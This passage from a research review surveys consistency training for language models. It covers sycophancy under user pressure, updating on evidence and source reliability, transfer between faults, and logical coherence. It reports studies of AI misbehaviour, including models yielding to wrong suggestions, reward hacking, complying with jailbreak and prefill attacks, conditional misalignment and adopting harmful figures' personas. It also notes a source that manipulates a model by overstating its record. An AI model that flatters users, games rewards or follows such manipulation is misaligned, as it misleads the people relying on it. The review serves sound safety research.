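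The experiments used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B yielded on 71% of its right answers and updated on 61% of its wrong ones. Wording the same note as the user's own opinion lowered updating to 54%, and the other three models also updated less often.

Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama to keep its correct answers under pressure. The side effect on updating from reference notes depended heavily on the task. On a fact-checking dataset, yielding to pressure fell by 33 percentage points, but updating fell by 54. On questions about obscure facts, yielding fell by 42 points and updating rose by 10.

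Training on both goals together gave better results. Llama 3.1 8B yielded less and updated more on three of the four datasets, and Gemma 3 4B improved on every measure except one updating score, which fell by half a point. But on two datasets, Llama 3.2 3B still got better at one goal and worse at the other. Qwen3 8B had yielded on only 17% of its right answers before training, and it yielded more on three datasets afterwards. Ma and colleagues stress that the trade-off can survive joint training, but their results also show that joint training often removes it.

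Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a model can judge a cue. Every reference note supports the right answer and every bare challenge proposes a wrong one, so a model could succeed by changing its answer whenever it receives a note. Ma and colleagues did not test false or conflicting evidence. Fanous and colleagues found that rebuttals with citations caused the highest rate of changes from right to wrong answers, which suggests that this gap is serious.

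To find the components behind yielding and updating, Ma and colleagues also ranked MLP neurons and attention heads for each behaviour by how much they contributed to the shift between the right and wrong answers. On a dataset of common misconceptions, the two behaviours shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 heads. The average changes in activation that pressure and evidence caused also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of around 0.6 (1 would mean identical directions).

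This overlap helps explain why suppressing one behaviour can suppress the other. However, the baseline in each case was a conversation with no second turn, so some of the shared components may respond to any follow-up message. A neutral follow-up would be a better baseline. The researchers also steered the models after removing the part the two directions share. This raised the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36, so the two behaviours are at least partly separable.

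### Making the cue right half the time

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the training data so that the cue didn't help predict the correct answer. They gave Qwen3 4B two-option questions with a claim such as "90% of people choose" one of the options, and made the claim right half the time. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for resisting a wrong claim and a penalty for following one. The model also lost reward for rejecting a right claim, but it earned no bonus for agreeing with one.

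Training on balanced data avoids the most obvious failure, which is learning to oppose the crowd. When Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong claims, the model kept its original choice more often when the claim was wrong (84% of the time, up from 64%) but less often when the claim was right (71%, down from 90%). With balanced data, the figures were 80% and 90%.

Accuracy on clean prompts also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so the effect of the cue has to be measured against each model's own clean accuracy. Before training, a right claim about popular opinion raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 6.9. After training, a right claim still raised it by 7.5 points, but a wrong one lowered it by only 1.1. This apparent selectivity did not carry over to claims about authority, which were absent from training. For those, a right claim raised accuracy by 5.5 points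 before training and 3.5 after, while a wrong one lowered it by 3.9 points before and 8.8 after. The test had only 432 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

Wang and colleagues define their goal as invariance, meaning that the model gives the same distribution of answers whatever the cue. Their method teaches a model to ignore cues better than training on wrong cues alone, because the model does not learn to do the opposite of what the cue suggests. They did not aim to teach the model when to trust a cue, and a cue that is right half the time on two-option questions gives the model no reason to learn this.

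### Comparing the two answers

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, directly trained a model both to resist wrong claims and to accept right ones. Two language models debated trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn. The researchers scored each reply by whether it gave the right answer and how many right answers followed later in the debate. They then paired replies to the same turn and trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring one, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The training set contained equal numbers of pairs favouring resistance and acceptance.

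Each cell below gives the model's accuracy when the other speaker argues against a right answer, followed by its accuracy when the other speaker corrects a wrong one.

| Model | Untrained | Trained only to resist | Trained only to accept | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% / 66% | 65% / 22% | 21% / 63% | 53% / 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% / 59% | 55% / 19% | 28% / 57% | 62% / 60% |
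| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% / 62% | 51% / 14% | 42% / 66% | 80% / 69% |

Training only for resistance made the smaller models resist more often without making them more selective, since the two figures still add up to less than 100%. It slightly reduced resistance in the 70B model, and in another test some training runs produced models that refused to answer at all. Balanced training raised the sum to 112%, 122% and 149%, so it did more than change how often the models gave in. The resistance also transferred to question sets not used in training, where an adversary got the balanced 70B model to accept misinformation 23% of the time, down from 61%.

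Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the balanced Llama 8B would switch answers. The model tended to switch when it gave the proposed answer a higher probability than its own answer, and these two probabilities predicted its decision with 96% accuracy. How confident the speakers sounded had no significant effect, and neither did whether the proposed answer was correct once the researchers accounted for those probabilities.

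This is a limited kind of judgement. It lets a model recognise an answer that it failed to produce, but it would not help with a correct answer that the model finds implausible, however good the argument for it. The analysis did not measure how good the arguments were. It also covered only the trained model, so it doesn't show whether training created this way of deciding or strengthened an existing one.

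### Weighing the source

If a model can't tell from its own knowledge who is right, it could consider how reliable the source is. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, argue that the usual training data make this impossible to learn. Models trained on these data learn to resist a bare assertion and to accept testimony that comes with a reason, but no label depends on whether the source is reliable.

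They tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by changing how much weight DPO gave to accepting testimony. At zero weight, the model never accepted a reliable source, and it rejected a worthless one (right half the time) in 85% of cases. At the highest weight, it accepted the reliable source 97% of the time and never rejected the worthless one. The rates of accepting the reliable source and rejecting the worthless one added up to between 84% and 108% at every setting, compared with 119% before training. Training changed how deferential the model was, and the model lost some of its initial ability to tell the two sources apart.

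Yang and Yeung then add the source's reliability to the data. The model receives clues that should give it confidence *p* in an answer, while a source asserts the opposite and states that it is right with probability *r*. In log-odds, the evidence for the model's answer is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and the evidence against it is ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), so the model should switch only when *r* is greater than *p*. For example, a source that is right 75% of the time should persuade a model that is 70% sure, but not one that is 80% sure.

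After DPO on such examples, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64% before training. The source reliability at which it switched rose from about 0.75 when *p* was 0.6 to about 0.89 when *p* was 0.9. This threshold should have risen from 0.6 to 0.9, so the model adjusted for its own confidence, but not enough. Although trained only on decimals, it scored 81% when reliability was given as a percentage, but 43% when the source's record was given as a count, such as 3 out of 4 cases. It scored 66% on reliability values absent from training, many of which were close calls.

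Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct responses scored only 50%, and the model's decision to switch did not depend on its confidence. A second preference method, IPO, worked as well as DPO. BCT is also supervised fine-tuning, which may help explain why better targets failed to make it selective, though this evidence comes from one artificial task. Preference training alone is not enough, since the first experiment used DPO and produced only deference or stubbornness. The data must also include the information that separates good sources from bad ones.

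Accuracy was still 80% when Yang and Yeung used separate items for switching and for keeping an answer, so the training did not need to show the model both decisions on the same item. DPO scores examples one pair at a time, but the model learned a rule that connects its responses across many situations. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) also put missing information into the prompt, in their case how easily the evaluator is swayed. This reduced false agreement on simple sums, although three of their nine training runs failed.

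Yang and Yeung's model does not judge whether a source's stated reliability is true. When the source's claim conflicted with an independent audit, the trained model followed the audit in only 25% of cases, down from 46% before training. A source could therefore manipulate the model by overstating its own record. Yang and Yeung expect that teaching a model to prefer the audit would require examples in which the audit and the claim conflict.

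## Does consistency training on one problem help or harm on another?

Most of the transfer tests so far concern models that give in to suggestions. Consistency training can also target other faults that depend on the surrounding text, such as susceptibility to jailbreaks. If the training makes a model more consistent in general, training against one fault should help with the others. If it only teaches the model the kind of response found in the training data, its effect on another fault should depend on whether that kind of response is appropriate there.

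Gautam and colleagues trained three copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B, each against a different problem, and tested every copy on four. Lower scores are better on all four measures:

- **Sycophancy:** how much a suggestion increases the model's choice of the suggested wrong option, as a fraction of the same figure for the untrained model.
- **Harmful requests:** the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.
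- **Frustration:** a judge model's average score, from 0 to 10, for replies over 20 turns in which the user keeps rejecting the model's answers to maths puzzles.
- **Prefill attacks:** how much such an attack raises compliance with harmful requests.

| Trained against (method) | Sycophancy | Harmful requests | Frustration | Prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
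| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Frustration is the least familiar of the four. After many rejections, Gemma models write increasingly distressed replies, and a reader can recognise the distress in a single reply. BCT trained the model to answer as calmly as it had before any rejection, which nearly eliminated the distress.

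Oddly, the training in the jailbreak row more than halved sycophancy and nearly eliminated frustration but did not reduce compliance with harmful requests, the problem it was meant to fix. Compliance can be reduced in the same model, since AttCT training on jailbreak data halved it to 0.24.

### Errors in the table

Gautam and colleagues give contradictory accounts of the most alarming number, the 0.87 in the last row. In their main text, they report that training against frustration did harm, raising compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%. In an appendix, they give the same two numbers as *refusal* rates, for which higher is safer, and credit BCT with a large improvement.

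The two readings contradict each other, and the appendix's fits the rest of the paper better. The appendix compares the 0.87 with 0.65 for a control model trained on ordinary instructions, to work out how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning alone. The paper's introduction also says that ACT, AttCT and MLPCT made refusal worse when trained on frustration, and their scores of 0.34 to 0.39 are worse than the untrained model's 0.49 only if they are refusal rates. The 0.49 itself is plausible on either reading, because the untrained model complies with about half of the requests. If the appendix is right, compliance fell from about 51% to 13%, and the table's clearest case of harm is a large benefit.

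Two other entries look doubtful. The 0.04 for sycophancy seems to be the raw rate after training (0.039), not a ratio. Dividing by the untrained rate of 0.267 gives about 0.15, which is still a large reduction. The 0.42 in the jailbreak row is presumably a true ratio, because the text describes it as a reduction and a raw rate of 0.42 would be an increase. The second doubtful entry is the untrained prefill score of 0.52, which matches Llama 3.1 8B's score in an appendix, where Gemma's is 0.36. The two tests may have used different prompts, but if 0.36 is the right baseline, no copy improved by more than 0.02.

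### Do the problems need the same correction?

Gautam and colleagues propose that training on one problem helps with another when both need the same correction, and does harm when they need opposite ones. Sycophancy and jailbreaks both involve confident, misleading text, and the model should hold firm against both. The correction for frustration is to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

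In the table, training against jailbreaks reduced frustration from 4.50 to 0.81, almost as far as training against frustration did. If the two problems needed opposite corrections, training on either should have made the other worse. If the 0.87 is a refusal rate, each kind of training helped with the other problem, which would suggest a shared correction rather than the conflict the researchers describe.

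The account also predicts that sycophancy training and jailbreak training should each help with the other problem. Jailbreak training did reduce sycophancy, but sycophancy training left compliance with harmful requests almost unchanged (0.47). The difference may come from the methods, since one copy was trained with BCT and the other with MLPCT.

The choice of method probably also explains why sycophancy training raised frustration to 5.91. Training directly on frustration with MLPCT raised the score to 5.87, and ACT and AttCT raised it too. These methods match a model's internal state on two prompts, but a long conversation full of rejections contains a lot of text with no counterpart in the original question. The increase can therefore be explained without assuming that resisting suggestions conflicts with staying calm.

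If the baseline of 0.52 is right, all three copies scored lower, and therefore better, on prefill attacks. The account explains this for the sycophancy and jailbreak copies. Under the same account, the frustration copy should have become more compliant, because these attacks also call for refusal, but its score improved to 0.40.

Training against frustration had little effect on sycophancy (0.94). A broader test with eight kinds of bias supports the account better. Average bias rose slightly, from 30.9% to 33.0%, but bias from distractor arguments rose by 14.4 percentage points. Gautam and colleagues suggest the model learned to engage politely with other views when it should have pushed back.

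Even for a single problem, whether training helps or harms can depend on the format of the prompt. The researchers tested the frustration-trained model on prompts containing facts about notorious people, which can lead a model to take on their views. On a scale where 100 is fully aligned, training raised the model's score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts were in one position and lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they were in another. The desired correction is the same in both cases, so it can't alone determine whether training helps.

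Some of the transfer may come from fine-tuning in general. The control model was trained on 1,868 ordinary instructions with no consistency objective, yet its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 3.20. It also resisted wrong suggestions on 74% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 65% for the untrained model and 71% for the model trained against frustration. A similar control would be most useful for the jailbreak row, where training changed the other problems but not jailbreaks.

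### Transfer within one problem

BCT transferred more predictably between versions of the same problem. Before training, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model given 32 biographical facts about a harmful figure adopted that figure's identity 93% of the time. Gautam and colleagues trained it on facts about Hitler alone, and the rate fell to zero for all 44 figures in the test. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. But both trained models also stopped adopting harmless identities, which the original model had adopted 97% of the time. They had learned to ignore all biographical context, much as BCT teaches models to ignore right cues along with wrong ones.

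BCT also helped with conditional misalignment, in which bad behaviour returns when a prompt resembles the training data. The researchers trained three models on narrow harmful data with inoculation prompts. The models gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. The researchers then used BCT to train each model to give its ordinary answers when the prompt was present. Fewer than 200 examples per model brought the rate close to zero, while the same amount of ordinary instruction training only partly reduced it.

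The effect extended to paraphrases and indirect versions of the inoculation prompt, where misalignment was at most 4%. Some misalignment remained under the strongest general prompt, which openly asks for malicious behaviour. Here BCT extended good behaviour to more prompts, but only because the model already behaved well without the inoculation prompt.

### Different methods, different internal changes

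The comparison in the table varies both the problem and the training method. To compare the methods on a single problem, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with each of four methods and measured the average change in its activations on 300 prompts.

ACT, AttCT and MLPCT produced similar changes in one middle layer, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's change was nearly unrelated to theirs in that layer and partly opposed in a later one (cosine similarity of −0.22 to −0.45). Generic fine-tuning did not reproduce the direction shared by the first three methods.

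All four changes affected the answer through the residual stream. When the researchers added any method's change to the untrained model and then cancelled its effect on the residual stream in a middle layer, almost all of the effect on the answer disappeared. On questions that consistency training had fixed, copying one layer of the ACT-trained model's residual stream into the untrained model was enough to correct 78% of the answers.

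BCT's direction may differ because the model learned little from the training, which weakens the evidence that BCT itself is different. In the same paper's tests, BCT barely reduced this model's sycophancy on held-out prompts (from 0.436 to 0.418), while the other three methods reduced it to about 0.1 or lower. The analysis also does not test the account of shared corrections, because every model was trained on sycophancy. A direct test would apply one method to several problems and check whether similar internal changes go with better transfer.

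### Starting from a model that misbehaves

Consistency training usually relies on the model's clean answers being good. Africa and Mani tested what happens when they aren't. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to show one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models. The faults were sycophancy, emergent misalignment, reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) and reliance on a spurious correlation between the word "ambiance" and a good restaurant review.

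They then applied seven methods, including BCT and ACT, in 602 runs. In the other five, the model answers new prompts, a procedure selects or revises the answers, and the model trains on the result. One samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest average log-probability. Another keeps an answer only if the model agrees with it when asked in a different format, and a third prompts the model to improve its own draft.

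If consistency training had no systematic effect, each fault would decrease in about half of the runs. The last two columns of the table below give the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
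| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The large reductions under ACT and BCT may partly reflect damage to the models. The models averaged 25.7% on MMLU after BCT and 28.2% after ACT, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to exploit a loophole. Consistency training may not have caused all of this damage, since Mistral 7B scored at chance under every method.

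The pattern also changed with model size. In ten runs that applied the five methods that train on selected or revised answers to 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking always rose, by 23 points on average, but emergent misalignment always fell. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models carry out reward hacks more coherently, which would make the hacks harder to remove.

Consistency training could also reduce one fault while making another worse. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests where higher scores are less safe, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, rising in 489 of 494 runs. Even runs that reduced the trained fault therefore usually made the model more compliant with harmful requests. The starting score was so low that some of the increase may come from models regaining the ability to give usable answers.

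### Selecting the highest-scoring answer

Africa and Mani study methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with score *s* is misaligned. They prove that if η never decreases as the score rises, the selected answer is at least as likely to be misaligned as an ordinary sample, and drawing more samples never lowers that risk. If η never increases with the score, neither selecting the top answer nor drawing more samples raises the risk.

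For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are sycophantic. A single sample is sycophantic 40% of the time. With three samples, the chance that at least one scores high is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, so the selected answer is sycophantic with probability

0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If the percentages are reversed, the result is 0.25. If both groups are sycophantic 40% of the time, selection makes no difference.

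Most of the experiments were close to this last case. When the researchers divided answers into ten groups by score, the misalignment rate usually varied by less than ten percentage points between groups. In one example it ranged from 47% to 56%, so selecting by score could not have moved it by more than nine points. Diverse decoding, which chooses between answers generated in three different ways, reduced reward hacking by 28 points on average, far more than selecting on such a weak signal could explain.

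Selecting among answers was also unnecessary. On Llama 3.1 8B, three methods reduced reward hacking by 15% to 22% when the model produced one answer per prompt, compared with 7% to 10% when it produced 16.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Africa and Mani ran a control without scoring or selection to isolate the effect of training on a model's own outputs. The model wrote one answer to each prompt by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and was trained on those answers. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, compared with 9.1 for the five methods that select or revise answers. Emergent misalignment fell in 80% of runs, though by only 0.8 points on average.

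It may seem strange that a model can change by copying itself. If it trained on a fair sample of its own answers, the updates would cancel on average, because

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = ∇Σ *p*(*y*) = 0,

where the sum covers all possible answers *y*. A fault present in 40% of answers would also be present in 40% of the training data. But greedy decoding doesn't give a fair sample, and nor do the low temperatures that most of the other methods use, which favour likely tokens. Training then moves the model towards its most typical answers. Africa and Mani argue that this shift in the distribution of answers, and not the choice between candidates, is the main cause of the changes.

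This helps explain why one fault became less common and the other more common, though both started at nearly the same rate. If a model cheats in 76% of its answers to a prompt, but in five different ways that each make up about 15% of the answers, then the honest answer, at 24%, is the most common one. Training on the most common answer therefore reduces cheating. If 76% of the answers are instead sycophantic in the same way, the same training reinforces sycophancy.

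The outputs are broadly consistent with this. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacks varied widely. The KL divergence between the labels that 8- and 70-billion-parameter models produced for the same prompts was also about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

On this picture, however, greedy self-training should increase sycophancy, and it did not clearly do so. Sycophancy fell in only 30% of runs, but its average change was −0.7 points. Africa and Mani conclude that the selection and scoring steps of the other methods cause the increase. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that scores are a poor indicator of misalignment. Among those methods, the two largest average increases came from having the model refine its draft (7.8 points) and grade a single answer (6.0 points), neither of which selects the best of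 several samples. Only one of the five methods increased sycophancy significantly more than the greedy control, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Why sycophancy rose here and fell elsewhere

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy, while Africa and Mani found that both increase it on average. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. The models in the earlier study usually gave good answers to clean prompts, so training on those answers helped. Africa and Mani's models already agreed with users' wrong answers 78% of the time, so training on their outputs tended to reinforce this habit.

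This explanation works well for the methods that train on the model's replies to users, but less well for BCT. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and doesn't mention a user's answer, so the model has nothing to agree with. A model fine-tuned on about 20 examples of confirming a user's answer might produce words of approval anyway, or the increase might be another effect of damage to the model. BCT's increase is also less certain than ACT's. Sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs under BCT, a split that could easily be chance, but in only 2 of 20 under ACT.

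The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. The methods that select or revise answers increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but changed it by an average of only −0.2 points on the instruction-tuned version. Both versions had gone through the same sycophancy training, so a sycophantic starting point does not always lead to more sycophancy. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing again afterwards.

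### Mirrored political prompts

A developer can avoid copying a model's existing faults by specifying the desired behaviour separately. Phan, Kim and colleagues do this for political bias in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). They ask a model to praise and criticise 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Each reply may be defensible, but the two together show bias if, for example, the model adds caveats to its praise of only one subject.

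They report two scores. For sentiment consistency, a judge model reads both replies together and compares how they treat the two subjects. For helpfulness consistency, the judge scores each reply separately and averages the results. Despite its name, the second score measures a single-output behaviour, because a model that helped both sides equally badly would be consistent but score poorly.

The training also scores each reply separately. For each topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one reply with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant. The judge then places the trained model's reply between them on a five-point scale. A reply at the midpoint scores 4, one step to either side scores 2, and an extreme scores 1. The reward is this score multiplied by 3 for a substantive reply, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a useless reply. A substantive, balanced reply gets 12, a substantive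 but slightly slanted one 6, and balanced fence-sitting 4.

The researchers mixed 500 of these prompts with 500 that reward direct help with one-sided requests. They argue that training on the first kind alone would encourage hedging, while training on the second alone would leave the slant in place. They saw a similar trade-off when they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's even-handedness instructions in a system prompt. Its sentiment consistency rose from 39% to 51%, but its helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%. Training the model Qwen3-14B on both kinds of prompt raised sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%.

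The improvement carried over to new tests. On a separate set of paired political requests, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. In a test less similar to the training, the model chose between outcomes affecting different groups of people, and its choices were used to estimate how many lives in one group it treated as equal to one in another. Its valuations of racial groups typically differed from its valuation of white people by a factor of 38 (10^1.58) before training and about 3 (10^0.52) afterwards. The gap also narrowed for religions and political orientations, but much less for public figures.

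This is some of the best evidence that training on one relation can improve another, because none of the training prompts asked the model to choose between lives. But Phan and colleagues compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so they can't separate the effect of training for political balance from that of reinforcement learning in general. Training for balanced descriptions also moved the model's policy preferences towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7.

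The reward treats the midpoint between the two reference replies as balanced, so if one reply is more slanted than the other, the midpoint is off-centre and the trained model learns that bias. Phan and colleagues suggest using the same design against sycophancy, with one sycophantic and one contrarian reference reply. They have not tested this, but it would avoid using a sycophantic model's own answers as targets.

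## Does training on some logical relations make a model coherent on others?

Training a model for political balance also changed how it traded off lives, but there is no rule for how those two relations should be connected. Logical relations allow a cleaner test because logic determines which answers are consistent. If a model learns to give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, an experimenter can check whether its answers also follow logical rules it wasn't trained on.

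| Relation | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1 | A 70% chance of rain means a 30% chance of no rain |
| Entailment | A statement is no more probable than anything it implies | "She won gold" can't be likelier than "she won a medal" |
| Reversal | A fact holds when read in the other direction | If Karen is Jennifer's mother, Jennifer is Karen's child |
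| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same answer | "Is it raining?" and "Is rain falling?" |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | A 50% chance of rain, and an 80% chance of wind if it rains, make a 40% chance of both |

Paraphrase is an invariance, like resistance to cues. The other relations require different answers to fit together.

### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

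Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5, and uses these as the dollar prices at which it will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the statement on them is true. A trader sells the model both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps $0.10 either way. If the prices added up to less than $1, the trader would buy both tickets instead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

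*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is safe from Dutch books exactly when one probability distribution could have produced them all. The largest guaranteed profit per ticket, here $0.05, therefore measures incoherence. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it works for events that haven't happened yet. Andrews proposes using it as a training penalty.

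In 2023, Fluri and colleagues used logical checks to test systems on questions whose answers people can't easily verify. A chess engine stronger than any human gave different winning chances to mirrored positions, and GPT-4 sometimes gave an event and its negation probabilities that didn't add up to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to ten rules of probability. A forecaster fails a check if a trader could make at least as much profit from its answers as from probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation and paraphrase checks but only 18% to 27% of the entailment checks. Entailment only requires one probability to be no larger than another, so a noisy forecaster can satisfy it more easily than a rule that requires an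 exact sum. The lower failure rate therefore doesn't show that o1-mini understood entailment better.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found that forecasts about stock returns were still substantially incoherent. The incoherence was worse when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

### Facts that do not reverse

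In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" usually fails to learn that B is A. Akyürek and colleagues measured it in Llama 2 7B in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024). After fine-tuning on facts such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model named the parent correctly 95.3% of the time, but named the child correctly 2.2% of the time when given the parent.

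The training objective makes this less surprising. Fine-tuning makes "Karen Lawrence" more likely after a phrase about Jennifer's mother, but nothing in the loss does the same for "Jennifer Lawrence" after a question about Karen's child.

Models use the same facts more flexibly when the facts are in the prompt than when they are learned through fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues found this advantage on both reversals and simple syllogisms, though it was smaller for reversals with nonsense words. Fine-tuning still produced some correct syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association may be enough for some of them, since training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may make "All X include Z" more likely. Association gives the wrong answer when "all" becomes "some", because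 the conclusion no longer follows.

Their remedy is to have the model draw inferences from facts in its prompt and add those inferences to the fine-tuning data. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for both reversals and syllogisms. Because the method writes out the consequences before training, the improvement doesn't show that the model learned to derive them from its weights.

Deductive closure training (DCT), the earlier method of Akyürek and colleagues, works similarly. Given a statement, the model writes others that the statement implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each is true. An algorithm then finds the most probable set of true/false labels that is logically consistent, and the model trains on the result.

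For example, suppose the model gives statement A a 60% chance of being true but gives statement B, which A implies, only a 20% chance. Judged separately, A is true and B is false, which is inconsistent. Of the remaining combinations, both false has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, both true has 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and A false with B true has 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. DCT marks both as false because that combination is the most probable.

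DCT raised accuracy on the reversed parent questions from 2.2% to 48.3%. On two sets that linked people to descriptions, reversed accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7% and from 3.0% to 15.7%. DCT prompted a model for implications in general, which can include reversed facts, so some of the gain may come from training directly on those facts. The experiment therefore can't show that learning one relation improved another.

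DCT also helped models work out the consequences of new information. If a model learns that the UK has a different prime minister, it should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. With ten new facts, models trained with the best version of DCT answered 42% of such questions correctly, compared with 0.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 new facts, the figures were 15% and 4%.

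Another of their tests, which comes closer to separating the relations, used 250 pairs of statements that can't both be true, such as that Zendaya was raised in the US and that she was raised in Scotland. The untrained model accepted both statements in 34.4% of pairs. Training on contradictions reduced this to 12.0%, but training on contradictions and implications together reduced it only to 19.2%. Adding implications did not help with contradictions and may have diluted the training.

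Training on statements the model already rated as probable, with no logical step, reduced the figure to 20.4%. Factual accuracy also rose by about nine percentage points under every version, which may explain much of the improvement in coherence.

### Answering a question and checking the answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, then rejected "7+8=15" when asked whether it was true. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured this mismatch between producing an answer and judging it in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*. A model that always agreed would score perfectly if asked only "Is this correct?", so they sometimes asked for a wrong answer or shuffled the options. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

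Li and colleagues had the model Alpaca-30B answer questions and check its own answers, then fine-tuned it only on the pairs in which the answer and the check agreed. Three rounds raised its consistency from 65% to 94%. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, left it at 63%, so the filtering mattered. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar writing styles, a different set of factual questions and new categories of harmful question, with gains of 15 to 21 percentage points. All of these tests measured the trained relation, agreement between answers and checks, so they don't show whether the model also became better at negation or entailment.

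*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) defines two related properties but does not train models to have them. Hypothetical consistency means that a model can predict its own output in another context. Compositional consistency means that a model gives the same answer to a question whether it answers in one step or in stages. For example, its answer to "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" should match the runtime it gives for the film it names as best.

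To test hypothetical consistency, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to pick their own continuation of a text from five options. The strongest, text-davinci-003, picked correctly 26% to 37% of the time, while the smaller models did about as well as guessing (20%).

### Training on some rules and testing others

Researchers have rarely tested whether training a model on one logical relation makes it more consistent on another. Most studies that train a model on a relation test it on the same relation with new material. In their 2025 survey, Novikova and colleagues found few methods that increase consistency.

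Paleka and colleagues tested other rules, but without training. Their program prompted GPT-4o mini with several logically related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the trader's profit. Adjusting for negation or paraphrase made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably help with other rules or make the forecasts more accurate. Since the model's weights never changed, this is only weak evidence about what training would do.

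Reinforcement learning on individual forecasts produced broader changes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 54,000 forecasting questions. The reward depended on whether each forecast was right and how well its stated probability fitted the outcome, with no term for consistency between forecasts. On the ten checks from Paleka and colleagues, the average profit a trader could make from the model's inconsistencies fell by 15%. It fell by 75% on conjunction (the probability of two events together), 67% on entailment and 33% on paraphrase, but rose by 46% on negation.

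A general drift towards lower probabilities could produce part of this pattern. A model that gives both an event and its negation 30% breaks the negation rule. Lower forecasts for two events also make it easier to satisfy the conjunction rule's lower limit, P(A) + P(B) − 1. The profit scores alone can't confirm this explanation, but they show that a model can become more coherent on most relations without training on any of them, while becoming less coherent on one of the simplest.

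The most direct test of transfer between relations comes from Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. The main experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple facts and penalized it by the profit a trader could make on two relations. One was negation. The other was agreement between formats, in which the same proposition appears as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The penalties were

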